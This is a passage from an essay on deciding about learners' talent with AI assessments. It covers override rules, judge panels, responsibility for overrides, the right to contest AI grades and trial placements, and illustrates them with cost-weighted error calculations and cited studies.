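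These figures are invented, and reasonable people would choose others, for example because refusing a good surgeon also harms the patients she would have treated. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe setting such a threshold as an ethical decision that the decision-maker has to make. A school that buys a placement tool with a fixed cut-off lets the vendor make that decision.

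### Divided authority and one-way overrides

How often a teacher's overrides need to be right also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If both errors are equally bad, more than half of her overrides have to be right. If B = 4 and C = 1, an override that raises a verdict is worthwhile when it has more than a 20% chance of being right, while one that lowers a verdict needs more than an 80% chance. The tutors who overruled GPT-4 were right 29% of the time. With these values of B and C, a teacher who was right equally often would help by raising verdicts but do harm by lowering them.

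This is the best argument for a *one-way override*, which can change a verdict in only one direction. The Dutch rule on secondary-school advice is an example, although there the test overrides the teacher, and can only raise the teacher's verdict. For an enrichment class, the school could admit a child if either the teacher or the test supports her. For a surgical licence, the override should only allow rejection, so that any examiner can block a candidate but none can approve her alone.

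Larger panels can reduce both kinds of error at once. Suppose the judges make their mistakes independently, and each recognises 70% of able learners and wrongly confirms 10% of the others.

| Who has to say yes | Able learners confirmed | Others wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| A single judge | 70% | 10% |
| Either of two judges | 91% | 19% |
| Both of two judges | 49% | 1% |
| At least two of three judges | 78% | 3% |

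A panel helps much less if its members tend to make the same mistakes, so each should judge from different evidence, such as classroom observation, a test or an interview.

One-way overrides also work well only when there is room for everyone who passes. If a class has only 20 seats, a teacher who raises one child's verdict takes a place from another, whose teacher may have been less insistent. The school then has to compare the children directly, and a rule that seems to protect them will mostly help those with determined advocates.

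A more serious objection is that people who share a decision may each leave it to the others, as the professor and the integrity officer at Adelphi University seem to have done. But an institution can collect several opinions and still make one person responsible for the result and for explaining it to the learner.

### Who answers for an override?

A cautious teacher has a reason to follow the software even when she doubts it. If she overrules it and the student struggles, everyone knows whose decision it was, but if she accepts its assessment and a talented student spends the year bored, probably nobody will notice.

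Making teachers formally responsible for every result doesn't ensure that they read the work. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a study of Estonia's national exams, interprets EU law as requiring teachers or trained assessors to remain responsible for final scores. But Sparrow and Flenady predict that if AI grades are usually accurate, teachers will soon stop reading the work and still take the blame when a grade is wrong. Evidence of automation bias makes this plausible, but they didn't test it.

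It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they could control. The teacher should answer for her judgement of the work she read, the head for giving her enough time to read it, and the company for faults in the software that it knew about or should have found. A school could also ask the teacher for the same record, such as her name and one sentence about the student's work, whether she accepts or overrules the software's assessment, so that accepting it is no longer easier.

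### The learner's right to challenge

A wrong refusal harms the learner most, and she may know things nobody else does, such as that she was ill on the day of the test. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, including those about university admission. They model this right on due process, the legal principle that people are entitled to fair procedures, and want it to supplement general regulation of AI systems.

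A right to contest is worth little unless some kinds of evidence oblige the institution to change its mind. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three:

- equally well-supported models disagree about the person
- the system had wrong information about her
- the system ignored evidence that would have changed the decision

A girl might show that another test of equal quality placed her in the advanced class, that a scanner cut off half her answers, or that she had been solving harder problems at a mathematics club. Freiesleben and colleagues also argue that the usual technical explanations of a model's output aren't enough to overturn a decision. At best, these explanations show that the model makes mistakes about similar people, which leaves open whether it made one about her.

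Some university instructors already give students a right to have a human review an AI grade. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of handwritten exams, every student could have the instructor regrade their exam without giving a reason. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework*, reports that his students endorsed a right to appeal any AI grade to a human without penalty. Their endorsement is weak evidence of what students would demand unprompted, because the AI-generated exercise had offered that right as an example. Pisan honoured the right by not counting the AI's scores towards anyone's grade, so students had no AI grade to appeal.

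Who hears the challenge also matters. In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025), a language model wrote the replies to students who objected to an AI grade. That may be enough if a student only needs to clarify an ambiguous sentence, but a model that misinterpreted her idea the first time may well do so again.

Appeals don't help a girl who believes her test result. Huq thinks individuals may be "too erratic and uncertain a safeguard" against excessive trust in machines, and prefers regular audits.

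*The Theoretical Foundation of Socratic Tests* (2026) offers a partial answer. In the conversational exam it proposes, an AI examiner may put a false premise to a student. If she spots the mistake, the grading system excludes that premise for every student who met it, including those who weren't assertive enough to object. Her objection can protect the others from a shared error, but it can't do much for a classmate whose particular talent the examiner missed.

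Allowing repeated retests also makes it more likely that a learner will pass by mistake. If a test wrongly confirms 10% of those who lack the ability, and each attempt is independent, a learner without the ability who takes it five times has about a 41% chance of passing at least once. A school can accept that risk for an enrichment class with room to spare, but a surgical board would need to limit the number of attempts or require several passes.

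### Giving the learner a chance

A judgment about talent is a forecast, so a verdict can't settle it the way a mark settles how good an essay is. If the school gives the girl a trial place for a term, it can compare the forecast with how she does.

The cost formula also applies to trials. Suppose a trial costs 0.2 on the scale where B = 4 and C = 1, and reliably reveals whether she can do the work. A trial is then better than refusing her if 0.2 is less than 4p, which means p is above 5%, and better than giving her a permanent place if 0.2 is less than 1 − p, which means p is below 80%. The school should refuse or admit children outright only if their chance is below 5% or above 80%, respectively, and offer the rest a trial.

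In the example of 1,000 learners, trials for the 135 flagged learners would mean a loss of 27 units, much less than the loss from 95 undeserved permanent places. But the test also missed ten exceptional learners among the 865 it didn't flag. Trials for all 865 would mean a loss of 173 units and prevent a loss of only 40. For these learners, the school needs something that takes much less time and effort than a term in another class, such as a short task that is new to all of them.

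Real trials are less reliable than this. A girl who has never studied algebra may fail because the term was too short or the teaching was poor. She also misses her ordinary lessons, and if the school sends her back, she may take it as proof that she has no talent. The Dutch research on school tracks found that some pupils were worse off after moving up. A school can reduce the harm by telling her beforehand that the trial also tests the class and making it easy for her to try again the next year.

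Success can be ambiguous too, because she may have had the ability all along or developed it through good teaching. The Florida pupils who filled spare seats in gifted classes made large gains without having met the gifted standard. The difference hardly matters for her placement, since the school wants to know what she can do with good teaching.

When failure would hurt other people, a trial needs someone who can step in. A trainee surgeon, for example, can operate beside a senior colleague who takes over if something goes wrong. This makes the trial much safer for patients, but it takes up the time of senior surgeons who could otherwise be operating.

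Even with a trial place, somebody has to decide at the end of the term whether the girl stays, and her teacher's judgment may conflict with the test result again. But whoever decides will then have a term of her algebra work to look at.
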